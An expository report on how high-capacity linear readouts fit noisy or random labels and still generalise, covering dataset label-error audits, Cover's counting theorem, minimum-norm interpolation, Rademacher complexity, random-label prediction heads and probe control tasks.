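# Memorisation of noise by high-capacity readouts, and when it is compatible with good generalisation

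## What readouts, label noise and memorisation are

A readout, also called a head, is the last part of a machine-learning model. The earlier parts turn an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, and the readout turns that list into a prediction. During training the model receives examples with labels, which are meant to be the right answers but may be wrong. A flexible readout can learn to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, by using details peculiar to single inputs. Statisticians have long treated such a perfect fit as a warning that the model will do badly on new inputs, and often it does. But many models fit a good deal of mislabelled data and still predict new inputs about as well as anything could. Since the late 2010s, researchers have published many papers on when this happens.

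### Representation and readout

An image classifier can be split into a feature extractor and a readout. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) uses ViT-B/32, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes. Everything in the network up to the last layer is the feature extractor. Its output for a photograph x is a vector z(x), the *representation*, whose entries are the *features*. The last layer is the readout, and it is linear. For each class k, it has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k, and it computes the score w_k · z(x) + b_k. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

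The readout receives only the photograph's representation, z(x), so it must give two photographs with identical representations the same label. When every photograph has a slightly different representation, a readout may be able to use those differences to fit even labels that make no sense.

A model's *training error* is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its *test error* is the share it gets wrong among examples from the same source that were not used in training. Test error estimates the true risk, which is the probability of a mistake on a random new input. The ViT-B/32 of Becker and colleagues ended with a training error of about 7% and a test error of about 33%. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two, here about 26 points.

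*Capacity* is the number of arbitrary labels that a readout can fit on given features. With two features, each input is a point in the plane, and a linear readout separates two classes with a straight line. It can fit any labelling of three points that do not lie on one line, but any set of four points has a labelling that no line can separate. The readout's capacity, measured as VC dimension, is therefore three. The number of adjustable parameters is not a reliable measure of capacity. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because any number of points can be placed so that, for every possible labelling, some value of α fits it.

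### Label noise and the errors nobody can avoid

Label noise is the part of the labels that cannot be predicted from the input. If 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset are flipped at random, a rule that always names the correct class still matches only 90% of the labels. No predictor can do better on average, so the *Bayes risk* is 10%, and a predictor's *excess risk* is its expected error rate minus that 10%.

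When 10% of labels are flipped, measured error includes inputs where the rule is right but the label is flipped, and inputs where the rule is wrong and the label is not flipped. If the rule names the wrong class on a share e of inputs, its measured error is 0.1(1 − e) + 0.9e, or 0.1 + 0.8e. A measured error of 14% therefore means that the excess risk is 4 points and the rule is wrong about the true class on 5% of inputs.

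*Interpolation* means fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. A model that interpolates 1,000 training examples from this dataset has zero training error but outputs the wrong class for about 100 of them.

### Wrong labels in standard datasets

Ten per cent label noise is plausible. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used image, text and audio datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). An algorithm flagged labels that clashed with a model's predictions, and five crowd workers then judged each flagged example (or, for the two largest datasets, each of a sample). On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated mean error rate of 3.3% is a lower bound, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm did not flag.

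Newer audits check every image by hand and find more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, with the help of model suggestions. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, twice the earlier figure. That total includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The paper makes no claim about ImageNet's training images, which are the ones a readout would have to fit.

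*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a check of all 400,000 scanned pages in the main benchmark for document classification, which took seven student volunteers about two years. Overall, 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The overall rate was nearly the same in the training portion alone.

| Dataset | Contents | Wrong labels | Audit |
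|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (test) | handwritten digits | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 (test) | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| IMDB (test) | film reviews | 2.90% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 (test) | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet (validation) | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% | Northcutt and colleagues |
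| ImageNet (validation) | the same images, all relabelled | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
| QuickDraw (all) | sketches | 10.12% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| RVL-CDIP (all) | scanned documents | 10.5% | Larson and Leach |

Many wrong labels are predictable, so these percentages don't yet measure label noise as defined above. RVL-CDIP contains several hundred placeholder pages with the words "image not available", and most of them are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 with a different label. The usual label is wrong, but a model can reproduce it by learning a simple rule, without memorising any single page. Northcutt and colleagues also judged the errors in their datasets to be mainly systematic.

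Ambiguity has the opposite effect. A third of ImageNet's validation images show objects from more than one class, and the original label names only one of them, typically the one whose search query retrieved the picture. An auditor will not count such a label as an error, but nobody could tell from the picture which of the acceptable labels the dataset uses. The unpredictable share of a dataset's labels can therefore be lower or higher than its audited error rate, and the audits do not establish which.

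Label errors are also much more common among examples that models persistently get wrong. Half of ImageNet-Hard, a test set rich in images that models misclassify, comes from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares that half with an earlier relabelling of the ImageNet validation set. Human raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of the images in that half, against 6% for the validation set as a whole.

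### Three things called memorisation

"Memorisation" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a model can memorise in one sense without doing so in another. This report is mainly about fitting labels that no rule predicts, as when a photograph's label has been flipped at random and the model still outputs the flipped label.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) calls a label memorised if the model predicts it only because that example was in its training set. A model retrained without the example would probably not predict that label, and the drop in probability is the example's memorisation score. A memorised label can be correct. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in so many ways that a model may need one in its training set before it can label them as birds. The placeholder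 pages in RVL-CDIP have wrong labels, but Feldman's definition does not count them as memorised, because the other placeholder pages are enough to predict each label. A randomly flipped label that a model fits will usually count as memorised in both senses.

For large language models, memorisation mostly means reproducing training text word for word. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extractability. A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability, a sign that its weights contain information about the passage. The passage is extractable if a prompt reliably makes the model output it. Verbatim output does not by itself prove memorisation, since a model told to repeat a sentence will repeat any sentence. Less contrived tests can also mislead, because some text is easy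 to guess. The language model OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token snippets (a token is a word or part of one) of Wikipedia text from outside its training data about 24% as often as snippets from inside it. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a claim of memorisation needs a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have seen.

Feldman's definition uses the same kind of comparison, between a model trained with the example and one trained without it. Memorisation is easier to identify when labels are assigned purely at random, because nothing can predict them. A model that reproduces a whole set of such labels well above chance must have stored something about the individual examples.

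### The classical expectation and the puzzle

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes the textbook view that a family of models under-fits if it has too little capacity to capture real patterns, and over-fits if it has so much that it picks up spurious ones. In this view, test error plotted against capacity is U-shaped, and the aim is to choose the capacity where it is lowest. A standard statistics textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman concludes that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

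If an interpolating model is trained on the dataset with 10% flipped labels and tested on the same inputs with freshly drawn labels, it outputs the old label for each input. The old and fresh labels are each wrong with probability 0.1, independently, so they disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Every interpolating model has this error rate on the test, while the perfect rule has an error rate of 10%. In *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, Curth (2024) makes the same point for numerical predictions, where an interpolating model's squared error is double the noise variance, and points out that much of classical statistics measured error this way.

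Modern machine learning evaluates models on new inputs, where the calculation no longer applies. Fitting a label fixes the model's output only at that training point. With plentiful data, the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, does carry the 18% over to new inputs, but other interpolating models do not necessarily do so. Curth adds that performance can also be worse on new inputs than on old ones, because a model with no error at its training points may still predict poorly between them.

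She also objects that the term "benign overfitting" contradicts itself, because "overfitting" already implies that predictions suffer. She prefers "benign interpolation", but the older term is still the established one.

Interpolating models commonly make good predictions, which is puzzling. Belkin and colleagues note that practitioners routinely choose networks large enough to reach zero training error easily, and that these networks often predict new data very accurately. Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that standard image networks can fit labels assigned entirely at random, so the explanation is unlikely to be that such networks have less capacity than their size implies.

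Interpolating models can generalise very differently, which is easiest to see in a task small enough to compute exactly. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, built one in which a single feature determines the correct label, another 16 features are irrelevant, and the label is flipped at random with probability 0.2 on half of the inputs and 0.1 on the other half. The Bayes risk is 0.15. He trained five learners on 4,096 examples, and all five ended with a training error of 0.001. The excess risk was 0.131 for a full-depth decision tree, 0.125 for the nearest-neighbour rule, 0.064 for gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, and 0.005 for a random forest, which averages many trees. It was 0.001 for a learner that Nikolaou designed for the purpose, which uses a look-up table for the training inputs and a smoothed vote for all others. The decision tree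 therefore errs on about 28% of new inputs and the forest on under 16%, although their training errors are the same.

### Why no theorem is contradicted

Such results cannot refute classical learning theory, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. The theory's central theorem is that a class of models has finite capacity if and only if a large enough sample will very probably bring the training error of every model in the class close to its true risk, whatever the source of the data. A high-capacity class lacks this guarantee, but its models need not predict badly. The guarantee is a worst-case one, covering every conceivable source of data, so a very flexible class can lack it and still do well on the sources that people actually meet.

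Their argument also relies on a distinction between the generalisation gap, which classical bounds control, and the excess risk, which is what matters for the claim that interpolation is benign. If the Bayes risk is q, an interpolating model has zero training error and a true risk of at least q, so its generalisation gap is at least q no matter how much data there is. With 10% flipped labels, the gap is at least 10 percentage points, but the excess risk can still be zero, with the true risk and the Bayes risk both at 10%. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* attributes the problem to bounds that are looser than they could be. For noisy labels, this seems to understate the problem, since the gap is real and no tighter bound could remove it.

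The classical theory no longer explains why a model predicts well. Many different functions fit the same noisy labels perfectly, and some of them predict badly, so we need to explain why training arrives at a good one. The usual answer is that training favours simple solutions, meaning smooth functions or small weights, among all those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because the old theorems tie good prediction to the simplicity of a class of models, and they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model. A preference for smooth solutions helps if the pattern in the data is smooth in the same sense, but that assumption about the data needs its own justification. Their objection is strongest against the general claim that simplicity explains generalisation. For a linear readout on features with known statistics, one can state the assumption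 explicitly and calculate how much harm the fitted noise does.

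## How a flexible readout fits labels that follow no rule

A linear readout with enough features can fit any labels, including labels from coin tosses. A counting argument gives the exact number of features it needs. When training minimises squared error, an exact formula gives the weights it reaches. With both results, we can calculate how a single wrong label changes the readout's predictions on new inputs.

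### Counting the labellings

Take n training inputs, each with a representation of d numbers, and give each input one of two labels. There are 2^n ways to do this. A readout with weight vector w and no constant term predicts one class when w · z is positive and the other when it is negative, so its boundary is a flat surface through the origin. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that such a readout can produce, and the result now goes by the name of Cover's theorem, after the version he published in 1965:

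L(n, d) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} C(n−1, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero if b exceeds a. The points must be in general position, meaning that any d of them (or all of them, if there are fewer than d) are linearly independent. Their positions don't otherwise matter.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Suppose some boundary produces a given labelling of the first n points. If a boundary with that labelling can pass exactly through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the point in either class, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. A boundary that must pass through a given point has one fewer degree of freedom, so L(n, d−1) of the old labellings yield two new ones. Hence L(n+1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d−1), and repeating this step down to a single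 point, which can have either label, gives the sum above.

With d = 3 features and n = 6 points, the readout can fit 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 labellings, half of the 64 possible. With three points it can fit all 8, and with four it can fit 14 of 16. The result for four points matches the earlier example of a straight line in the plane, because a line that need not pass through the origin is equivalent to a readout through the origin with a third feature that always equals 1.

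In general, the readout can fit every labelling while n ≤ d, and exactly half of them at n = 2d. When d is large, the fraction it can fit drops very steeply around n = 2d. With 1,000 features, a readout can fit all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 points, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points. Cover therefore proposed 2d as the natural capacity. Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025) point out in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* that, below two points per dimension, a perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the labels follow any rule. They also calculate, with a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, that an analyst who searches for the best subset of features can fit more than two random labels per feature kept.

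The threshold is lower, at n = d, if the readout must match its targets exactly, as zero squared error on labels of +1 and −1 requires. Each example then gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights, and n such equations can be solved for arbitrary labels only if n ≤ d. When n is between d and 2d, a readout can usually put every point on the correct side of the boundary but cannot make every score exactly +1 or −1.

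*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives both thresholds for data in which some labels are random and the rest follow a linear rule. The threshold for fitting exact numbers stays at d regardless of the mixture. The threshold for putting every point on the correct side rises as more labels follow the rule, because those labels are easier to fit together. With 10% of labels flipped, the paper's formula puts this second threshold at about three points per dimension.

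Language models choose among many thousands of tokens, not two classes, which reduces the number of arbitrary labels a readout of a given size can fit. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, consider a d × d weight matrix that must match each of n random input vectors with its own partner among n random output vectors, scoring the partner above all the other outputs. They proved that, for large d, a suitable matrix exists if d² is above 2n ln n but not if it is below. The logarithm arises because the partner must outscore the highest-scoring of the n − 1 other outputs. For d = 1,000, the formula allows about 46,500 pairs. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) reports that matrices of realistic size do somewhat better. When they are trained with the usual classification loss, recall drops sharply from perfect, but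 at a larger number of pairs than the theory for the large-d limit predicts.

When a readout can fit noise, its predictions on new inputs depend on which solution training reaches. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if readouts that fit all the training labels can disagree about its class. When the labels are random and d is large, almost every new point is ambiguous until n passes 2d.

### The smallest weights that fit

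Let Φ be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training representations, and let y be the vector of labels. A weight vector w fits every label if Φw = y. If the rows are linearly independent and there are more features than examples (d > n), infinitely many weight vectors fit every label.

One can write any of them as w = Φᵀa + v, where Φᵀa is a weighted sum of the training representations and v is perpendicular to all of them. The part v has no effect on the training predictions, because Φv = 0, but it adds its own squared length to that of w. The shortest solution therefore has v = 0. What remains is the equation ΦΦᵀa = y, and solving it gives the *minimum-norm solution*:

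w = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y

The readout's score for a new representation z is Σ a_i (z_i · z). Each training example contributes its similarity to the new input, z_i · z, multiplied by a coefficient a_i that depends on all the labels.

Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest, reaches the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero, even though the squared error does not reward small weights. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that each example changes the weights by some multiple of its own representation, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of the training representations and never gain a component v. If the error reaches zero, the weights are the only such sum that fits. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) adds that descent from any other starting point ends at the fitting solution closest to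 that point. The minimum-norm solution is also the limit of ridge regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights, as the penalty shrinks to zero.

Classifiers more often minimise the logistic loss, which keeps falling as correct scores grow and never reaches zero. The weights then grow without limit, but their direction settles on the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training input a score of at least 1 on the correct side. With enough features, this vector is also the shortest one that fits the ±1 labels exactly. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that, for n inputs with d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the two solutions very probably coincide when d > 10n ln n + n − 1. That is about 70,000 features for 1,000 inputs. In their experiments with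 features of unequal variance, the solutions coincided well before the theory guaranteed it.

### Ten inputs and one wrong label

Suppose a training set has ten inputs, each represented by eleven coordinates. The first coordinate is a signal s, equal to +1 or −1, which is also the input's correct label. Each of the other ten coordinates is private to one input, equal to 1 for that input and 0 for the rest. Nine of the training labels are correct and one is flipped.

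Let b be the weight on the signal. The inner product of two different inputs is s_i s_j, and that of an input with itself is 1 + 1 = 2, so the equation ΦΦᵀa = y becomes

a_i + s_i b = y_i, with b = Σ s_j a_j.

Multiplying each line by s_i and adding all ten gives b + 10b on the left. On the right, the nine clean labels contribute +1 each and the flipped one contributes −1, for a total of 8. So b = 8/11, or about 0.727. The private weight of input i is a_i = y_i − b s_i, which is about 0.273 s_i for a clean input and −1.727 s_i for the flipped one.

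| Input with s = +1 | Signal part | Private part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training input | 0.727 | 0.273 | 1 |
| Flipped training input | 0.727 | −1.727 | −1 |
| New input | 0.727 | 0 | 0.727 |
| New input sharing 90% of the flipped input's private coordinate | 0.727 | −1.555 | −0.827 |

All ten training labels fit exactly, including the wrong one. A new input has none of the ten private coordinates, so its score is 0.727s and its predicted class is correct. The wrong label does reduce b, which would be 10/11 if that label were correct, but most of its effect is on a private weight that doesn't change the scores of ordinary new inputs.

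The readout could also have fitted the labels as a pure look-up table, with b = 0 and a private weight of ±1 for each input, but it would then have no basis for predicting the labels of new inputs. The look-up table has a squared length of 10, compared with about 4.2 for the minimum-norm solution. One shared weight that serves nine inputs adds less squared length than nine separate ones, so a preference for small weights favours the signal here.

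A different training method can lose this advantage. Adam and AdaGrad, two variants of gradient descent, scale each weight's steps according to the size of its past gradients, so weights on rare features can move as far as weights on common ones. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset with no wrong labels in which all examples share three features, one equal to the label and two constant. Each positive example also has one feature that no other example has, and each negative example has five. Adaptive methods and plain gradient descent both fit every training label. But when there are more positive than negative examples, the adaptive methods put equal weights on the three shared features and classify every new input as positive, while the minimum-norm solution classifies every new input correctly.

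*On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) presents a counter-example in which adaptive methods predict better than the minimum-norm solution. Small weights suit data like the ten inputs, which share the useful feature but not the useless ones.

### Two ways to break the example

The last row of the table shows one kind of failure, in which a new input closely resembles the flipped one, shares most of its private coordinate, and so gets the same wrong label. If the new input has a fraction p of that coordinate, its score is (0.727 − 1.727p)s, which has the wrong sign once p exceeds about 0.42. These errors occur only near the memorised point, and how much they matter depends on how many new inputs fall there.

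The other failure occurs when the signal stays the same but each private coordinate is 10 instead of 1. The inner product of an input with itself is now 101, the equation becomes 100a_i + s_i b = y_i, and the same steps give b = 8/110, or about 0.073. The readout still fits all ten labels, but almost entirely through the private coordinates, because a large coordinate needs only a small weight. A clean training input gets 0.927 of its score of 1 from its private coordinate.

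A new input now scores 0.073s. It is still classified correctly, because only the sign matters. But if the task were to predict the number s itself, the squared error would be 0.86, up from 0.07 in the original example and hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

More data can raise the signal weight again. With n inputs, private coordinates of size c and 10% of labels flipped, the weight is 0.8n/(n + c²). For c = 10, it climbs back to 0.727 at n = 1,000. As n grows further, the weight approaches 0.8 and the score approaches 0.8s. This is the average label of inputs with signal s, and therefore the best numerical prediction of a noisy label. The readout still fits every wrong label, provided each new training input has its own private coordinate.

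### Why classification tolerates more than regression

Real features are seldom perfectly private, so a new input usually picks up small contributions from the weights that fitted other inputs' labels. Muthukumar and colleagues describe the outcome with two quantities. *Survival*, S, is the learned weight on the true feature divided by its correct value. *Contamination*, C, is the typical size (the standard deviation) of what all the other features add to a new input's score. For Gaussian features and a target that depends on one of them, they derived

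excess squared error = (1 − S)² + C²

excess classification error = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(S/C).

A good numerical prediction needs S close to 1 and C close to 0, but a good classification only needs S to be much larger than C, even if both are tiny. In the example with large private coordinates, S is 0.073. If the contamination C is a tenth of that, the squared error is still 0.86, but the classification error is about 3%. If C equals S, the classification error rises to 25%.

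The gap does not close with more data in every case. Muthukumar and colleagues analysed n inputs with many more than n features, a few of them strong and the rest weak, with the true signal in one of the strong ones. In one version there are n^1.5 features, of which √n are strong, and the strong ones together hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance. A larger q therefore means a weaker signal. As n grows, the minimum-norm solution behaves as follows:

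| Strength of the signal | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| q below 0.5 | error vanishes | error vanishes |
| q between 0.5 and 0.75 | no better than predicting zero | error vanishes |
| q above 0.75 | no better than predicting zero | no better than guessing |

In the middle range, the signal weight shrinks towards zero, but the contamination shrinks faster. Flipping a share ν of the labels at random multiplies survival by a further 1 − 2ν, and these boundaries stay the same as long as ν is below one half. In the example with ten inputs, flipping one label reduces the signal weight from 10/11 to 8/11, which matches the predicted factor of 0.8.

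These results support the idea that a classifier can fit wrong labels and still generalise well, but they rest on strong assumptions. The features are Gaussian, and Muthukumar and colleagues chose the features' variances so that fitted noise always spreads over very many weak directions, which leaves the shrinking signal as the main cause of failure in regression. They also note that the proof does not extend to kernels, whose features can depend on each other in complicated ways.

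### Where private directions come from

The ten inputs had private coordinates by assumption. Real inputs can acquire something close to them when a model computes nonlinear features.

Cover's count also applies to fixed nonlinear features, because it depends only on the number of weights in the readout and not on the shape of the boundary in the original space. A readout on ten measurements and a constant has 11 weights and a capacity of 22 points. Adding all squares and pairwise products of the measurements as features gives 66 weights and a capacity of 132 points.

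Similarities between inputs show why the extra features are nearly private. Two random vectors with 100 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude. For a readout that uses only products of pairs of entries, the similarity is the square of that, about 0.01, and with products of three entries it is about 0.001. Each input's similarity to itself remains 1. As the products include more entries, ΦΦᵀ therefore approaches the identity matrix, which is what the private coordinates contributed in the worked example.

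A kernel gives such similarities directly, without a list of features. The minimum-norm solution can use a kernel unchanged because the solution's predictions depend only on inner products. Farné and colleagues show that for random inputs in high dimensions, the kernels they study act like a shared linear part plus a private part, and that any such kernel with a private part can fit all the training labels at any fixed ratio of inputs to dimensions. A hidden layer with fixed random weights behaves more like a kernel as it gets wider, and can fit all the labels only once it is wide enough.

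Trained hidden layers can also give individual examples their own directions. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compress inputs of 10,000 mostly zero entries into as few as two numbers and then reconstruct them. With few training examples, a two-number hidden layer placed the examples at the corners of a regular polygon, so that each had its own direction. These directions overlap, but an output step that sets negative values to zero can remove the interference. With thousands of examples, the networks instead gave directions to a few of the input's underlying features. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that this change came once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data.

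## Measuring memorisation with random labels

Researchers can use random labels to measure whether a real network gives individual training examples their own directions. They also use them to estimate how much a model can memorise, and to check whether a readout uses information in a representation or has only memorised its training labels.

### Rademacher complexity and its bound

Learning theory has a measure of capacity based on random labels, called *Rademacher complexity*. Take n inputs and toss a fair coin for each, writing the results as σ_i = +1 or −1. Then search a class of models H, with outputs of +1 or −1, for the one that agrees best with the coins. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over all possible tosses:

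R(H) = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ]

An agreement of r means the model matches a share (1 + r)/2 of the coins. A class with only one model has complexity zero, because fixed outputs match half the coins on average. A class that can fit every labelling has complexity one. A linear readout with three features can fit 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, by Cover's count. On the other two it gets three of the four points right, an agreement of 0.5, so its complexity is (14 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/16, or about 0.94. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, only a very large class can fit all kinds of random labels.

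Theorists use the measure to limit how far true risk can exceed training error. In the two-class version that Becker and colleagues quote, the following holds for every model in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set:

true risk ≤ training error + R(H) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. If R(H) were 0.1, a model with no training error would have a true risk of at most about 12%. If R(H) were 1, the limit would be 102%, which every model satisfies. The bound is useless even when R(H) is 0.5, since a coin toss has an error of 50%.

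Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that common image networks come close to the extreme case. They trained a small version of the Inception network on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones, using the same training settings. Both runs reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing among ten classes gives. A larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet's roughly one million training images.

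Rademacher complexity depends on the class of models and the inputs but not on the labels, so it is the same for both CIFAR-10 runs. Any bound based on it must be loose enough to allow the 90-point gap between training and test accuracy in the run with random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap is only 14 points with the true labels. A smaller class, such as networks with small weights, could have a lower complexity, but Zhang and colleagues judged that existing bounds of that kind did not explain their results either.

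### A second readout for random labels

The accuracy that a model reaches on random labels is still informative about memorisation when the bound is not. Finding the best model in a class is impractical, as *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) points out, so researchers train a model and record how well it does. Training the whole network on random labels, however, gives no information about the features it would learn from a real task. Becker and colleagues examine those features with a *random label prediction head*, a second readout beside the ordinary one:

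1. Before training, they give every training image a random label, drawn from n possible ones, and never change it.
2. They attach a second linear layer with n outputs to the representation z(x), which the ordinary readout also receives.
3. The features and the ordinary readout learn from the class labels as usual, while the second layer learns to predict the random labels from z(x).
4. Errors on the random labels change only the second layer's weights. No gradient from them reaches the features, so the network learns its real task as it would without the head.

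The result is the random-label accuracy, the share of training images whose random label the head gets right. For ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, Becker and colleagues used 100,000 labels for 1,281,167 images, so about 13 images share each label and a random guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. By the end of training, the head had fitted about 70% of the random labels, and the ordinary readout had fitted about 93% of the class labels. The random-label accuracy began to rise at around the 20th of 90 passes through the data, slightly before training and test accuracy diverged.

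A narrower reading seems safer than Becker and colleagues' conclusion that the network memorises a substantial part of its training set. The features receive no information about the random labels, so only the head's weights can store them. The features supply differences between images that a linear layer can use. The head is also much larger than the ordinary readout. ViT-B/32's representation has 768 entries, so 100,000 outputs need about 77 million weights, compared with 768,000 for the 1,000 real classes. The 70% is therefore not the share of wrong class labels that the ordinary readout could fit, and it does not measure the effect that stored noise would have on predictions for new images.

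Still, the measure does track how much a network fits real noise. Becker and colleagues gave 10% of ImageNet's training images wrong class labels and varied three standard regularisation methods. The random-label accuracy and the network's accuracy in predicting the wrong labels fell together, and strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought both close to zero.

### What belongs to the features and what to the head

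Becker and colleagues saved the network after each pass through the data, froze its features and trained a new head from scratch on the same random labels. They did this to rule out the possibility that random-label accuracy was low early in training only because the original head had had little time to learn. The new heads also did badly on features from the early passes, and they failed to fit the labels on features from the untrained network. Learning the real task therefore makes the features more useful for memorising unrelated labels.

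Accuracy rises similarly when heads are attached after each of the network's 12 blocks, from nearly 0% after the first block to a high level after the last few. Each block receives only the previous block's output, so later blocks cannot contain more information about a photograph than earlier ones. They must instead make that information easier for a linear readout to use. In a text classifier, however, accuracy peaked at the seventh of 12 layers and then declined.

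A short calculation shows how far ease of use can differ from mere presence. Suppose every image has its own label. Give label k the weight vector z_k and the constant −|z_k|²/2. Its score on image i is then

z_i · z_k − |z_k|²/2 = ( |z_i|² − |z_i − z_k|² ) / 2,

which is highest when k = i. A linear head can therefore fit unique labels perfectly on any features, trained or not, provided that no two images have identical representations. If a trained head falls short of this, the obstacle is that training did not find such weights, which is harder when the differences between images are small. With shared labels there is no such guarantee, but there too the accuracy partly reflects how easy the weights are to find.

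Random-label accuracy also depends on the head's capacity. Each extra label makes guessing harder but also gives a linear head another weight vector. When Becker and colleagues increased the number of labels on CIFAR-100, the random-label accuracy of a WideResNet, a standard image network, fell at first, then rose until the head had memorised every label. To separate the two effects, they kept ten labels and added a hidden layer to the head. With a wide enough hidden layer, the head recovered far more of the labels from the same kind of features. By contrast, a small linear head with 1,024 labels could fit only small subsets of the dataset, although a larger one reached 100% on all of it.

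Random-label accuracy thus depends on both the features and the head, so comparing two networks requires the same head, number of labels and amount of data. When Becker and colleagues held these fixed and widened the WideResNet, the accuracy rose to 100%. Across widths, it also correlated strongly with the accuracy of the whole network when trained only on random labels. This supports using the head's accuracy as a stand-in for Rademacher complexity, at least for ranking networks of one design.

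Random-label accuracy is a poor stand-in for Feldman's memorisation score. Becker and colleagues measured it for each CIFAR-100 image by averaging 50 training runs. Repeated estimates agreed well (a correlation of about 0.9), so some images are consistently easier to memorise than others. But the correlation with published memorisation scores was only 0.08. Near-duplicate photographs, like the placeholder pages in RVL-CDIP, get low memorisation scores because each helps to predict the other's label, even if the model has memorised both. Random labels remove this help, so they test whether a readout can single out an image but not whether it needs to do so to predict the true label.

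### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers who study language models face the same problem when they use a *probe*, a readout trained on a finished model's representations to test what they contain. If a probe can predict each word's part of speech from the model's vectors, the vectors may represent grammar, or the probe may itself have learned the task from its training labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing each probe with a second probe trained on a control task with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, in proportion to how often each tag really occurs. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "garden" might always be labelled an adjective. The second probe can do well on new sentences, but only by identifying each word and outputting the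 tag it memorised. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence. With nearly 40,000 training sentences, the probes on its first layer performed as follows:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
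| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On real tags, the linear probe and the one with 1,000 hidden units are almost equally accurate. But the probe with the hidden layer can also learn arbitrary tags for most of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to regularise probes, hardly changed this ability to memorise. A much smaller hidden layer raised selectivity and hardly reduced accuracy on real tags.

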